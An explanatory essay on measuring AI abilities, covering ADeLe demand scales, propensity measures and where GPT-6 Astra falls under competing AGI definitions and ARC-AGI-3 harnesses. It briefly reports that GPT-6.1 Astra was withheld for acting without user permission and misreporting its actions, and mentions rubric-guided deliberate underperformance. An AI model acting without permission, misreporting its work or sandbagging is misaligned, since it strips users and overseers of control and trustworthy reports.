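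This version still lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Suppose a question requires reading a chart and writing code, with a₁ = a₂ = 1 and d = 0. A system with abilities of 3 in coding and −3 in vision has a 50% chance of answering correctly, the same as an all-rounder with 0 in both. That is too high if the system can't read the chart. Another version calculates a separate chance of success for each ability and multiplies them, which gives the specialist about 5% and the all-rounder 25%. Researchers have to decide which version suits each kind of question.

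The data requirements grow quickly with the number of abilities. With one ability, Ho and colleagues estimated about 250 numbers from their 1,324 scores, or roughly five scores per number. Four abilities would have required nearly 900 numbers, leaving about one and a half scores for each. Bayesian assumptions can stabilise such a fit, but the results then depend more on those assumptions.

Individual answers would help a great deal, since 179 models answering 500 questions each would provide 89,500 results, but they wouldn't make the models more varied. If every model in the data that is good at coding is also good at vision, no number of questions can separate the two abilities. Several versions of one company's model add less information than the same number of independently built systems.

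The fit also doesn't determine what the abilities are. Two axes called "coding" and "vision" fit the results exactly as well as "general capability" and "coding rather than vision", just as a map works equally well with its grid rotated. To name the axes meaningfully, researchers need a theory of the abilities, or questions chosen in advance to test only one ability each.

A simpler option is to estimate a separate one-ability scale for each area. Epoch AI already publishes versions of the ECI for software engineering and mathematics. Burnell and colleagues suggest using IRT to score each of their ten faculties, which would keep the profile while accounting for differences in task difficulty. People would also need to take the same tests, because scores estimated only from AI models can't show where a human would be on the scale. Rating each question's demands with a fixed rubric would also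 remove the need to infer its difficulty from whichever models took the test.

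## Scales that match task demands to abilities

Researchers can rate how much of each ability a question requires before anyone answers it, and then compare those ratings with a model's abilities. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is well below what the question demands. Item response theory instead estimates a question's difficulty from the results of whoever took the test.

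Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues use this example to introduce a method called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which they posted in March 2025. *Nature* published the paper in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*.

### Rating a question on 18 scales

Eleven of ADeLe's scales cover cognitive abilities, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover features that make a question harder without requiring more ability. Here are the ratings for two of the questions, a medical one about a 58-year-old man and one about a Baron Todd:

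| Scale | What the question demands | Medical question | Baron Todd question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and scan | Finding details among distractions | 2 | 3 |
| Verbal comprehension | Understanding text and ideas | 3 | 2 |
| Verbal expression | Putting ideas into words | 1 | 1 |
| Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | Forming new concepts and analogies | 0 | 1 |
| Identifying relevant information | Recognising what helps to solve the task | 2 | 2 |
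| Critical thinking | Monitoring and directing one's own thinking | 2 | 1 |
| Calibrating knowns and unknowns | Knowing the limits of one's knowledge | 1 | 2 |
| Mind modelling and social cognition | Working out what others believe, want or feel | 0 | 0 |
| Logical reasoning | Applying rules to reach conclusions | 3 | 2 |
| Quantitative reasoning | Working with numbers | 2 | 0 |
| Spatio-physical reasoning | Predicting how objects fit and move | 0 | 0 |
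| Applied sciences | Knowledge of medicine, law, engineering and similar fields | 5 | 0 |
| Everyday knowledge | What most people in a society pick up | 0 | 3 |
| Formal sciences | Knowledge of mathematics, logic and computing | 2 | 0 |
| Natural sciences | Knowledge of physics, chemistry, biology and similar fields | 4 | 0 |
| Social sciences and humanities | Knowledge of history, psychology, art and similar fields | 0 | 0 |
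| Atypicality | Handling an unusual question | 3 | 3 |
| Volume | Getting through a lot of work | 2 | 2 |

The knowledge levels roughly match stages of education, from elementary school at Level 1 to graduate study at Level 5. The medical question therefore needs graduate-level medicine and undergraduate-level natural science but only simple arithmetic. If a model that is good at mathematics gets the question wrong, the first thing to check is its medical knowledge.

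Each scale has a rubric with six levels, from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high), and three examples per level. One example question in the attention rubric is who wrote the Queensberry rules of boxing. The question is at Level 2 when it has four possible answers, each giving a man's approximate age as a distraction, and at Level 3 when it has a longer introduction and eight possible answers. Both versions require knowing the same fact.

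Atypicality and volume account for two common ways in which test results mislead. A model may have memorised a familiar question, which makes it look more able than it is. A test designer can also put ten easy sums into one question and count it as wrong if any sum is wrong, which lowers scores without requiring more mathematical ability. Unguessability, a separate number from 0 to 100, is the percentage of random guesses that would fail, so a question with four options gets 75.

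The categories come from research on people, animals and AI. Zhou and colleagues left out working memory and processing speed because they consider these human measures uninformative about AI. But most of the remaining scales are still human categories, and the levels depend on how many people could succeed. José Hernández-Orallo, a senior member of the team, has since argued against treating the human level as the goal. He and his co-authors wrote in *Science* in August 2026 that researchers should instead study diverse profiles of abstract capabilities and tendencies, according to the Spanish news report *El futuro de la IA* from Europa Press. ADeLe only partly fits this approach, because it can describe a system with a mixture of abilities very unlike a person's but has no scale for an ability that people lack.

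### A language model as the rater

GPT-4o rated the questions. For each rating, it received one rubric and one question, reasoned step by step, and gave a whole number from 0 to 5. Covering 16,108 questions on 18 scales took 289,944 ratings, far more than people could reasonably produce.

To check these ratings, five co-authors of the paper rated 900 questions, 50 for each scale, with three people rating each question. They discussed any question on which their ratings differed by two levels or more, and settled smaller differences by majority vote. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with an index that is 1 when ratings are identical and 0 when they vary as much as random ones. A common rule of thumb treats 0.7 as good. Agreement among the human raters averaged 0.83 before their discussions. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86, ranging from 0.75 for applied sciences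 to 0.94 for verbal expression and natural sciences.

These results show that people can use the rubrics consistently, but all five raters belonged to the team that developed the method. Some also lacked the knowledge to judge the hardest questions. Ratings by outsiders from different professions and countries would be a better test, especially for everyday knowledge, which varies between cultures.

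Using a language model to rate tests for language models may also seem circular. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) reply that the rater only applies a rubric written by human experts, and that its own abilities are not being tested. In the original study, though, GPT-4o was also one of the models tested. Zhou and colleagues used it to help grade the answers and to remove questions that seemed ambiguous, subjective or wrongly marked.

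If this had biased the results, the ratings might predict GPT-4o's successes unusually well. They do predict them better than any other model's, but so do two rival methods that don't use the ratings. GPT-4o therefore seems to be predictable in general, though its part in selecting the questions may have helped all three methods. A more serious limitation is that a rater may misjudge questions it can't answer, which are needed to test more capable models.

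### From answers to an ability

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models, including Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, which answered 68% of all the questions correctly. To find its ability in natural sciences, they kept only the questions on which no other demand was higher than the demand for natural-science knowledge. That left 3,785 of the 16,108. They then calculated the model's success rate at each level of demand and fitted a falling S-shaped curve:

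P = 1 / (1 + e^(k(x − m)))

Here x is the demand level, m is the level at which the model succeeds half the time, and k is the steepness of the curve. Zhou and colleagues define the ability as the area under this curve from Level 0 upwards, which is ln(1 + e^(km))/k. For a capable model with a reasonably steep curve, the area is close to m. Llama's ability in natural sciences is 4.3, so it has about an even chance of correctly answering a question at that level. If k were 1, it would correctly answer 79% of Level 3 questions and 33% of Level 5 questions.

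The area and the halfway point differ more for weak models. With k still at 1, a model with a halfway point of 0.5 has an area of about 1.0, and one with a halfway point of −1 has an area of 0.3. Using the area avoids negative abilities, which would make no sense on a scale where 0 means none. Repeating the procedure for the other 17 scales gives the model's full profile.

Unlike a percentage score, a model's measured ability doesn't fall when testers add more hard questions. Llama got 62% of the 3,785 questions right. If testers included each of the 699 questions at Level 5 another 500 times, its score would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level would be the same. This works only if new questions at a level are as hard as the old ones. Level 5+ has no upper limit, so a set of much harder questions could get the same rating and lower the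 model's measured ability.

The method has trouble with questions that make several equally high demands. The medical question counts only towards the curve for applied sciences, its highest demand. But the Baron Todd question has three demands at Level 3 (attention, everyday knowledge and atypicality), so a wrong answer lowers all three curves even if the system lacked only one of the abilities. Zhou and colleagues chose this compromise because questions that demand a single ability are very rare, and they accept that it makes the results depend on which demands tend to occur together.

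Ability estimates above 5 are especially uncertain. Zhou and colleagues make every curve fall eventually by adding an imaginary result of zero success at Level 20, which gets half the total weight in the fit. If a model answered every question correctly, any steep curve that dropped between Levels 5 and 20 would fit its results, so its estimated ability could be almost anything in that range. OpenAI's o1, the best model in the study, answered 84% of the questions correctly, and few of the questions were truly at Level 5. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics, from 5 to 10+, for questions that reach the top of the current ones.

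The profiles also depend on models performing as well as they can. Zhou and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer could use the public rubrics to choose which questions a capable model should fail, giving it the believable profile of a weaker model.

### What benchmarks measure

The questions came from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, so the ratings also show what those benchmarks test. A good test of logical reasoning should include questions that require many different levels of logical reasoning and little of any other ability. Many of the benchmarks failed to meet one of these two requirements.

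One set of questions from a civil service examination is meant to measure logical reasoning, but it also makes considerable demands on almost every other ADeLe scale, so a model could fail it through poor comprehension or missing knowledge. The reasoning section of LiveBench, a popular collection of tests, has a similar problem. TempReason, TimeDial and TimeQA are all meant to measure reasoning about time, but their questions cover too narrow a range of demands to separate strong models from weak ones. That criticism is less certain because ADeLe has no scale for reasoning about time and relies on related ones, such as logic.

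Averaging scores from several such benchmarks doesn't solve the problem, because the tests also differ in difficulty. ADeLe's profiles, which account for difficulty, show that larger models mostly gain knowledge, while models trained to reason step by step improve at logic, mathematics, identifying relevant information and social cognition. The social cognition result is based on only about 300 questions, so it needs a better test.

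### Predicting success on unseen tasks

If the ratings capture what makes questions hard, they should predict which new questions a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of the 15 models, using only the 18 demand ratings and unguessability. They compared these predictors with one that used the average of the question's word embeddings (numerical representations of words) and with a smaller Llama model that they trained to predict success from the question's text.

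The table gives two measures for each predictor. The first is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, so random guessing scores 0.50. The second, in brackets, is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates, in percentage points. The last column shows results for a predictor that used only atypicality, volume and unguessability.

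| What the predictor hadn't seen | All demand ratings | Word embeddings | Trained Llama | Three features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other questions from the same tasks | 0.84 (1.1) | 0.81 (3.2) | 0.84 (4.3) | 0.74 (0.6) |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 (2.2) | 0.74 (4.7) | 0.79 (7.5) | 0.70 (4.5) |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 (3.7) | 0.48 (11.4) | 0.69 (12.1) | 0.64 (8.9) |

These averages give more weight to the more accurate models. On familiar tasks, the demand ratings were no better than the trained Llama at separating right from wrong answers. Their advantage grew on new benchmarks, where the word embeddings did worse than guessing. The demand-based predictor also took only about 4 seconds to train on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the trained Llama. The 4 seconds don't include producing the ratings, which researchers can reuse for every model.

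The ratings' advantage is much smaller for the best model than on average. On new benchmarks, the ratings scored 0.83 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.74 for the trained Llama, but for o1 they scored 0.71 and the Llama 0.70. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker predictions for strong models mainly to a lack of very hard questions. That is plausible, but the method's usefulness for the newest models is unproven until someone tests it on harder questions.

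Atypicality, volume and unguessability alone provided more than half of the improvement over guessing, even though none of them measures a cognitive ability. But predictions made without them were almost as good, scoring 0.83, 0.80 and 0.73 in the three tests. The 18 scales evidently share much of the same information. A predictor using only six of the 19 numbers did nearly as well as the full one, scoring 0.74 on new benchmarks.

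The overlap between scales is a reasonable objection to reporting 18 separate abilities. Ratings for conceptualisation, for example, have a correlation above 0.8 with ratings on two other scales. Zhou and colleagues reply that the correlations partly reflect which benchmarks they chose, and that two demands can differ even if they usually occur together. Height and weight are correlated too, but a doctor still needs both. For AI abilities, questions that demand a lot of one ability and little of the other would settle this, but the current collection has few of them.

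The predictions also offer some evidence on whether strengths can make up for weaknesses. In another test, Zhou and colleagues predicted success with a formula instead of a trained predictor. They turned the gap between ability and demand on each scale into a chance of success, then used the generalised mean, which Fourati uses for AGI scores, to combine these chances with the chance of guessing correctly. An exponent of 0.25, between the arithmetic and geometric means, gave the best results, averaging 0.76. Those two means each scored about 0.74, so this is only slight evidence for partial compensation. The formula used abilities estimated from the same collection of questions, which makes this an easier test than predicting results on new benchmarks.

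### Difficulty that doesn't depend on the test takers

ADeLe rates a question's difficulty using only the question and a rubric, so testing more models can't change the rating, whereas in item response theory it can. ADeLe can also rate a new question before anyone has attempted it. Each model's abilities come from its own answers, so a company can measure one model without results from any others.

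A model can get a profile this way because it can answer thousands of questions, which would exhaust a person. Zhou and colleagues found that 6,179 selected questions gave nearly the same profiles as the full set. Tests for people usually have far fewer questions, so psychologists interpret one person's score using results from many people.

ADeLe's scale can still shift if the rater changes. Zhou and colleagues used one fixed version of GPT-4o as the rater and expect better models to give better ratings. If a newer rater moved many questions from Level 3 to Level 4, a model's measured abilities would rise even though its answers were the same. Researchers would have to re-rate the old questions and recalculate every profile before comparing models.

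The ratings are ordinal. Raters choose whole numbers by matching a question to a verbal description, which doesn't make the steps equal. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless describe the scales as ratio scales, on which Level 4 is twice Level 2. As a rule of thumb, each step up should make success about ten times rarer among people, but Romero and colleagues estimated that the real factor differs greatly between scales.

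Zhou and colleagues also suggest that doubling the demand should halve the logarithm of the odds of success, but the S-shaped curves they fit don't have this property. On these curves, the logarithm of the odds is k(m − x), where x is the demand, m is the demand at which the model succeeds half the time, and k sets the curve's steepness. The logarithm falls by the same amount with every level, so doubling x halves it only when x is a third of m. If m is 4, doubling the demand from 2 to 4 lowers the logarithm from 2k to zero, whereas half would be k.

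The scales are therefore safer for comparing models on the same ability than for claiming that one model has twice as much of it as another.

### Matching profiles to jobs

ADeLe's collection consists of text questions whose answers a computer can check. Zhou and colleagues excluded tasks that need long answers or have several correct ones, and they acknowledge that few of their questions require a model to interact with a changing environment. Someone could rate a week-long programming task as high in volume, but that rating wouldn't capture whether an agent notices its mistakes and fixes them before they ruin later work. There is no evidence yet that the method can predict success on such long tasks.

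Prunty and colleagues adapted the method for employers in August 2026. They compare a model's profile to a high jumper's best height, because knowing that someone can clear two metres is much more useful for predicting the next jump than knowing that they cleared 85% of past attempts at unknown heights. The researchers wrote their own rubrics for 18 work-related capabilities, covering memory, control of one's own thinking, understanding of objects and space, and social skills and communication, then used existing benchmarks to estimate the profiles of six AI systems.

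Rating every task in a company on these scales would take too long. Prunty and colleagues instead asked 410 employees in six occupational fields how important each capability was to their work. The survey asks employees about their own jobs, which they know much better than they know what AI can do. The answers also stay useful when a new model comes out, since only the model's profile has to change.

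The six systems' performance varied more between capabilities than between model families, so the systems seem to share many strengths and weaknesses. An employer may therefore gain more from choosing suitable tasks than from switching suppliers. Prunty and colleagues say the systems generally know a vast range of facts but perceive and act unreliably in visually complex settings. The jobs were also fairly similar, with different activities relying on a common core of capabilities.

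However, a capability's importance to a job doesn't determine the level the job requires. Suppose a receptionist's job depends equally on memory and social understanding and needs at least Level 3 in both. A system at Level 5 in memory and Level 1 in social understanding has the same weighted average as a system at Level 3 in both, but only the second meets both requirements. Averaging also treats the same level on different scales as equal, although Prunty and colleagues define each level only within its own capability. They accept that their scores don't show whether a system meets a required level, and recommend using them to choose which tasks to try first. A company would still have to test the system on the actual work.

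### Tendencies with no top level

A system can fail at a task it is capable of because of how it tends to behave. For example, it may detect that a question is beyond its knowledge but answer anyway. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post by one of Zhou's co-authors, had already described measuring such tendencies as a promising extension for AI safety. In February 2026, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues measured these tendencies, which they call propensities, in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*.

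In the usual formula, more ability never hurts performance, but a propensity, such as willingness to take risks, can hurt it by being either too strong or too weak. Suppose a system has to choose between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance of $30 is worth the most on average, at $15. A very cautious system takes the $10, and a reckless one gambles on the $500, which is worth only $5 on average.

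Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each question a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and multiply two S-shaped curves:

P = A × 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − l))) × 1/(1 + e^(−a(u − θ)))

Here θ is the system's propensity, a sets the steepness, and A makes the chance of success 100% in the middle of the band. The curves are also steeper when the band is narrow. In the gambling example, the scale measures caution and the band runs from −3 to 1. With a starting steepness of 1, the formula gives a system at −1 a 100% chance of choosing well. The chance drops to 54% at the upper limit of 1 and to 4% at 3. Removing the upper limit gives the ordinary formula for abilities.

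GPT-4.1 estimated the bands using rubrics that run from −3 to +3. The experiments covered four propensities: caution about risk, sociability, willingness to answer without knowing, and a preference for red over blue, which has little practical importance but makes a clear test case. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues pushed models from six families towards one extreme or the other and measured how far they moved. Propensities estimated on one set of questions predicted behaviour on others, and combining them with abilities gave better predictions than either alone.

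The questions were deliberately easy so that a lack of ability wouldn't hide the effect of a propensity. Ability and propensity are harder to separate in ordinary work, where a wrong answer could come from ignorance, overconfidence or both. The results also show that a capability ladder can rank systems by medical knowledge but not by caution, because the right amount of caution depends on the task.

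## Where GPT-6 Astra falls on different ladders

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and within a week two executives had suggested that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was here. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the launch press conference by welcoming reporters to "the AGI era", according to a column in Infobae, an Argentine news site. In an interview about Astra, he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived".

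*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize on launch day, reported record scores for the model on the foundation's test of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize saw meaningful progress in the results but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither executive gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Nobody can check their claims as they stand, but readers can compare Astra's published results with others' written definitions.

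### Five placements for one model

| Scheme | Evidence available | Evidence missing | Placement that can be defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, general and superintelligent AI | Results in mathematics, programming, computer use, science and unfamiliar games | Results on many other cognitive tasks; any comparison with large organisations | General, and AGI on some definitions; nothing supports superintelligence |
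| Google DeepMind's matrix | Fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels; 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Percentiles among skilled adults on a broad, agreed set of tasks | At least Emerging AGI; Competent AGI is plausible but unproven |
| OpenAI's five stages | OpenAI's statement that Astra has helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics | A success rate on jobs that last several days; any case of running an organisation | Reasoner, and Innovator in mathematics; Agent is uncertain |
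| OpenAI's charter ("most economically valuable work") | 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer; 41.4% on AutomationBench | A comparison with workers in most occupations | Undetermined |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score | Scores for the earlier models GPT-4 (27%) and GPT-5 (57%) | Tests of all ten abilities on Astra | No score |

Astra's mathematical ability counts much more on some of these schemes than on others. Helping to solve an open problem is enough to reach the fourth of OpenAI's five stages. On Google DeepMind's matrix, mathematics is one of many tasks, so even a perfect result hardly affects the overall level. Better mathematics can't raise the AGI score, because GPT-5 already had full marks in that subject.

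GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning, so success at new games could add at most 3 points to the AGI score. The most important missing result is for long-term memory storage, where GPT-5 scored zero.

The charter is harder to apply because most of Astra's scores on work-related tests are shares of tasks completed, which don't show how many workers would have done better. GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, does compare AI models with workers. Judges compare a model's work with an experienced professional's on tasks from 44 occupations, without knowing which is which. According to Infobae, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons, and GPT-5.2 Thinking reached 70.9% in December 2025.

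Those results are for earlier models, and the tasks came with complete instructions, whereas the charter requires "highly autonomous" systems. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, runs its own version of GDPval. In September 2026 it changed the fixed point of its scale from a human professional to an AI model, so its scores no longer directly compare systems with people.

Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity and its Epoch score of 167 don't determine any of these placements either, because neither measures Astra against people across a wide range of tasks.

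### Two scores on the same games

The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, so players have to explore, work out the goal, learn how the game responds and plan a way to finish. The score depends on whether they finish and how many actions they take, and 100% means playing as efficiently as people do.

Astra has two main results because ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. With it, a model keeps only the notes it chose to write from one request to the next. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so the model can continue it.

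| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, switching to the Provider Adapter added 36 points to Astra's score, while going from no reasoning to maximum effort on the Standard harness added only 28. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning on the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort on the Standard harness by 34 points. The 99.9% run was also cheaper than the 62.7% run, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

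On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, eight times the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and about twice the previous record of 30.2%, held by Claude Opus 5. News reports often overstate the improvement by comparing Sol's score with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness. TNW acknowledged making this mistake in its launch coverage.

OpenAI already knew how much the harness mattered. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that when Sol could retain its reasoning and use compaction, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

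Strands Agents, which makes open-source harness software, claims an even larger effect, reporting 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its own harness. That figure is unverified, and it is comparable with ARC Prize's results only if both used the same games. If the figure holds up, a near-perfect score doesn't distinguish Astra from a model that scored half as much on the Standard harness.

Which harness is fairer depends on the purpose. People keep their train of thought between moves, so the Provider Adapter is arguably closer to human conditions. It is also more useful to a customer who wants to know what OpenAI's software can do. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models because it gives every model the same help. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and 62.7% falls short of that.

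The comparison with human players also comes from the Provider Adapter. Before launching the test, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games. Its baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who finished. At maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels and 52% fewer per level on average. It therefore beat the typical player who finished, which is a higher bar than the typical player overall.

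This is strong evidence that Astra can learn a new game quickly. It is weaker evidence that Astra meets ARC Prize's definition of AGI, which is the ability to acquire any skill a person can, just as efficiently. Counting actions measures how much experience Astra needed within the game but leaves out everything it learned in training. The games also have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of ordinary life.

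In another setup, Astra could also run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to find a route, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. The human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

Anyone who assigns Astra a level therefore has to specify whether it applies to the model alone or to the model with its harness. Morris and colleagues rank systems by capability, which favours counting the higher score. But the resulting level applies to Astra with the Provider Adapter, and may not apply when the model runs with different software.

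### What nobody has tested on Astra

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, compared Astra's results with tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed since 1950. It found that no test is generally accepted and that Astra had not been directly evaluated on some of the proposed dimensions of intelligence.

The society had results only from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something its designers can't explain from its design. Astra would probably do at least as well as its predecessors at conversation, but that is an inference.

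Other proposals are designed for a different kind of system. The Wozniak coffee test, for instance, requires a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar house, which a language model can't attempt without a robot. Whether this counts against Astra depends on whether AGI requires a body.

Another test, by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, has ten very different tasks. The two would consider success on at least eight strong evidence of generality. Marcus cited the test in reply to Huang. Unlike the claim that "AGI has arrived", it sets a pass mark in advance.

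Other models produced some of the most impressive results. Within days of the executives' statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI attributes the proof to an unreleased model more capable than Astra, and says Astra helped to formalise and check it. The AGI Society rightly warns against crediting one system with the achievements of several.

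The same caution applies to failures. At the end of September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because in tests it sometimes acted without the user's permission and didn't always report accurately what it had done. Infobae's columnist lists this among the shortcomings of current AI, along with its lack of long-term memory and continual learning. These results are a good reason to doubt that OpenAI's newest models can safely work alone, but they come from GPT-6.1 Astra, not the GPT-6 Astra that Brockman was talking about.

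### Facts, definitions and systems

Arguments about Astra often combine questions that need different kinds of answer.

| Question | What people disagree about | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Can Astra work for several days without help? | Facts | Tests on such jobs, with a stated success rate |
| Does it retain what it learned last week? | Facts | Tests of long-term memory |
| Is a system AGI if it is broad but often wrong? | The definition | Agreement on how well an AGI has to perform |
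| Must an AGI learn from as little material as a person? | The definition | Agreement on whether training counts |
| Is its ARC-AGI-3 score 62.7% or 99.9%? | Which system | Naming the harness |
| Does the Navier–Stokes proof count? | Which system | Naming the model that produced it |

Better tests would answer the first two questions, but they wouldn't resolve the disagreements about definitions. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser interviewed several people who take opposite sides because their definitions differ. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google already regarded the language models of 2023 as AGI, so more evidence about Astra is unlikely to change his answer. He argues that predicting text requires so much knowledge of the world that mastering language makes an unlimited range of tasks possible.

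Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, has a far stricter standard. He expects a truly intelligent system to be more compact than a person, to have read much less, and to learn much better. Astra could improve at every task in the table of placements and still fail this standard if the improvement required vast amounts of text and computing power.

Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, has used Astra and finds that it does only things he could do himself, but faster. He also thinks it lacks a creative spark. His first point is a reason to deny that Astra is superintelligent, but not that it is AGI under a definition that requires only human-level performance. A system that could do everything one accomplished researcher can do would easily meet most versions of that definition.

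### Judging the definitions themselves

In June 2026 Aguilera Briones proposed a framework for comparing definitions of AGI by how well they would work as public standards. Aguilera Briones rates each one high, partial or low on five criteria:

1. Test: competent people could apply the definition and agree on the result.
2. Breadth: the definition fixes a wide range of domains before anyone sees a system's results, or requires success in new conditions.
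3. Autonomy: the definition makes clear whether the system has to act on its own. It may require autonomy or not, but it mustn't leave the question open.
4. Reference: the definition specifies which people, or what other standard, the system has to match.
5. Stability: results remain comparable over time, including after revisions.

The framework also has an unrated part that records who wrote the definition, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who can change the rules.

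Aguilera Briones then applied the definitions to the typical claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

| Family of definitions | Test | Breadth | Autonomy | Reference | Stability | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outperforming people on many tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
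| Economic value (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undetermined without evidence of AI replacing labour |
| Levels (Google DeepMind's matrix) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No, only Emerging AGI |
| Human intelligence tests (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No, because of gaps such as long-term memory |
| Efficient learning (ARC-AGI) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No, because systems did badly on new puzzles |
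| Scepticism about any single definition | Low | – | – | – | – | None |

The framework's most useful result is that the definition under which the claim is easiest to support is also the weakest public standard, because whoever makes the claim can choose the tasks. Disputes over the stricter definitions are easier to settle, though this doesn't show that those definitions are right.

The verdicts rest on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so they may not apply to Astra. The most outdated is the verdict on efficient learning, which relied on a 2025 competition where the best entry solved 24% of the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in the series. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 undercut much of that evidence, although ARC Prize still doesn't call the model AGI. Updating the verdict based on human intelligence tests would require new measurements, especially of memory.

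Some of the ratings are debatable. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues is rated "high" for having a test whose result people would agree on, even though the test has no fixed set of questions. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, rated them and ran the demonstration alone, and acknowledges that other people need to repeat the exercise before the framework counts as validated. The ratings also depend on what a definition is used for. A regulator who wants early warning might accept a definition that sometimes gives false alarms.

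The questions about interests apply to the September claims. Brockman helps run the company that built Astra, and Huang's company sells the chips such models need. ARC Prize is a non-profit and didn't build the model, but it designs its own test and decides when to change it. Neither executive's word can serve as independent certification, though none of these interests makes anyone's claim false.

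### Whether AGI is worth aiming for

A better definition might not help if AGI is the wrong goal. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the term makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals.

They describe an illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word and assume they want the same thing. They also argue that vague goals lead to bad science, because an experiment can't refute a claim that nobody has specified. Finally, they object to presenting a definition as purely technical when it reflects a view about which abilities matter. OpenAI's charter, for example, measures success by economic value, which is a social choice that people can reasonably reject.

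They call another problem "generality debt", by analogy with technical debt, the work that programmers leave for later when they take shortcuts. Developers who aim for a system that can do anything may put off deciding what it is for and how to test it. The word "generality" has at least eight meanings in machine learning, including variety of tasks, variety of input data, and success on data that the model hasn't seen.

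Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to pursue many specific goals, chosen with help from more disciplines and communities. They accept that Morris and colleagues avoid the illusion of consensus by discussing the disagreements openly. They are sceptical of tests like ARC-AGI because media attention encourages companies to chase the top score. People repeated the 99.9% figure without mentioning its harness, which is a fair example of what worried them. But ARC Prize published both scores and the conditions behind them, so outsiders could correct the comparison.

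Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' proposal is largely compatible with Aguilera Briones's framework, because researchers who stop aiming for AGI can still need a way to judge other people's claims that it has arrived. The argument for the proposal is strongest when a specific goal is available. For example, a hospital that wants fewer missed diagnoses can measure missed diagnoses, whether or not its system is an AGI.

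### "Super Intelligence" in US government documents

On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their communications, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. The US government thus adopted the name of the ladder's top rung for AI at every level. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* quotes Trump's reason: "it's not artificial. It's very powerful."

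According to the text in BusinessToday's *'AI is like fake news': Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence'*, the order defines Super Intelligence as whatever existing federal law defines as artificial intelligence, so it doesn't set a new standard of capability. That law covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. This probably includes an email program's spam filter, so the label doesn't indicate how capable a system is. Infobae's columnist contrasts this renaming with arguments about AGI, in which people use one word for several definitions.

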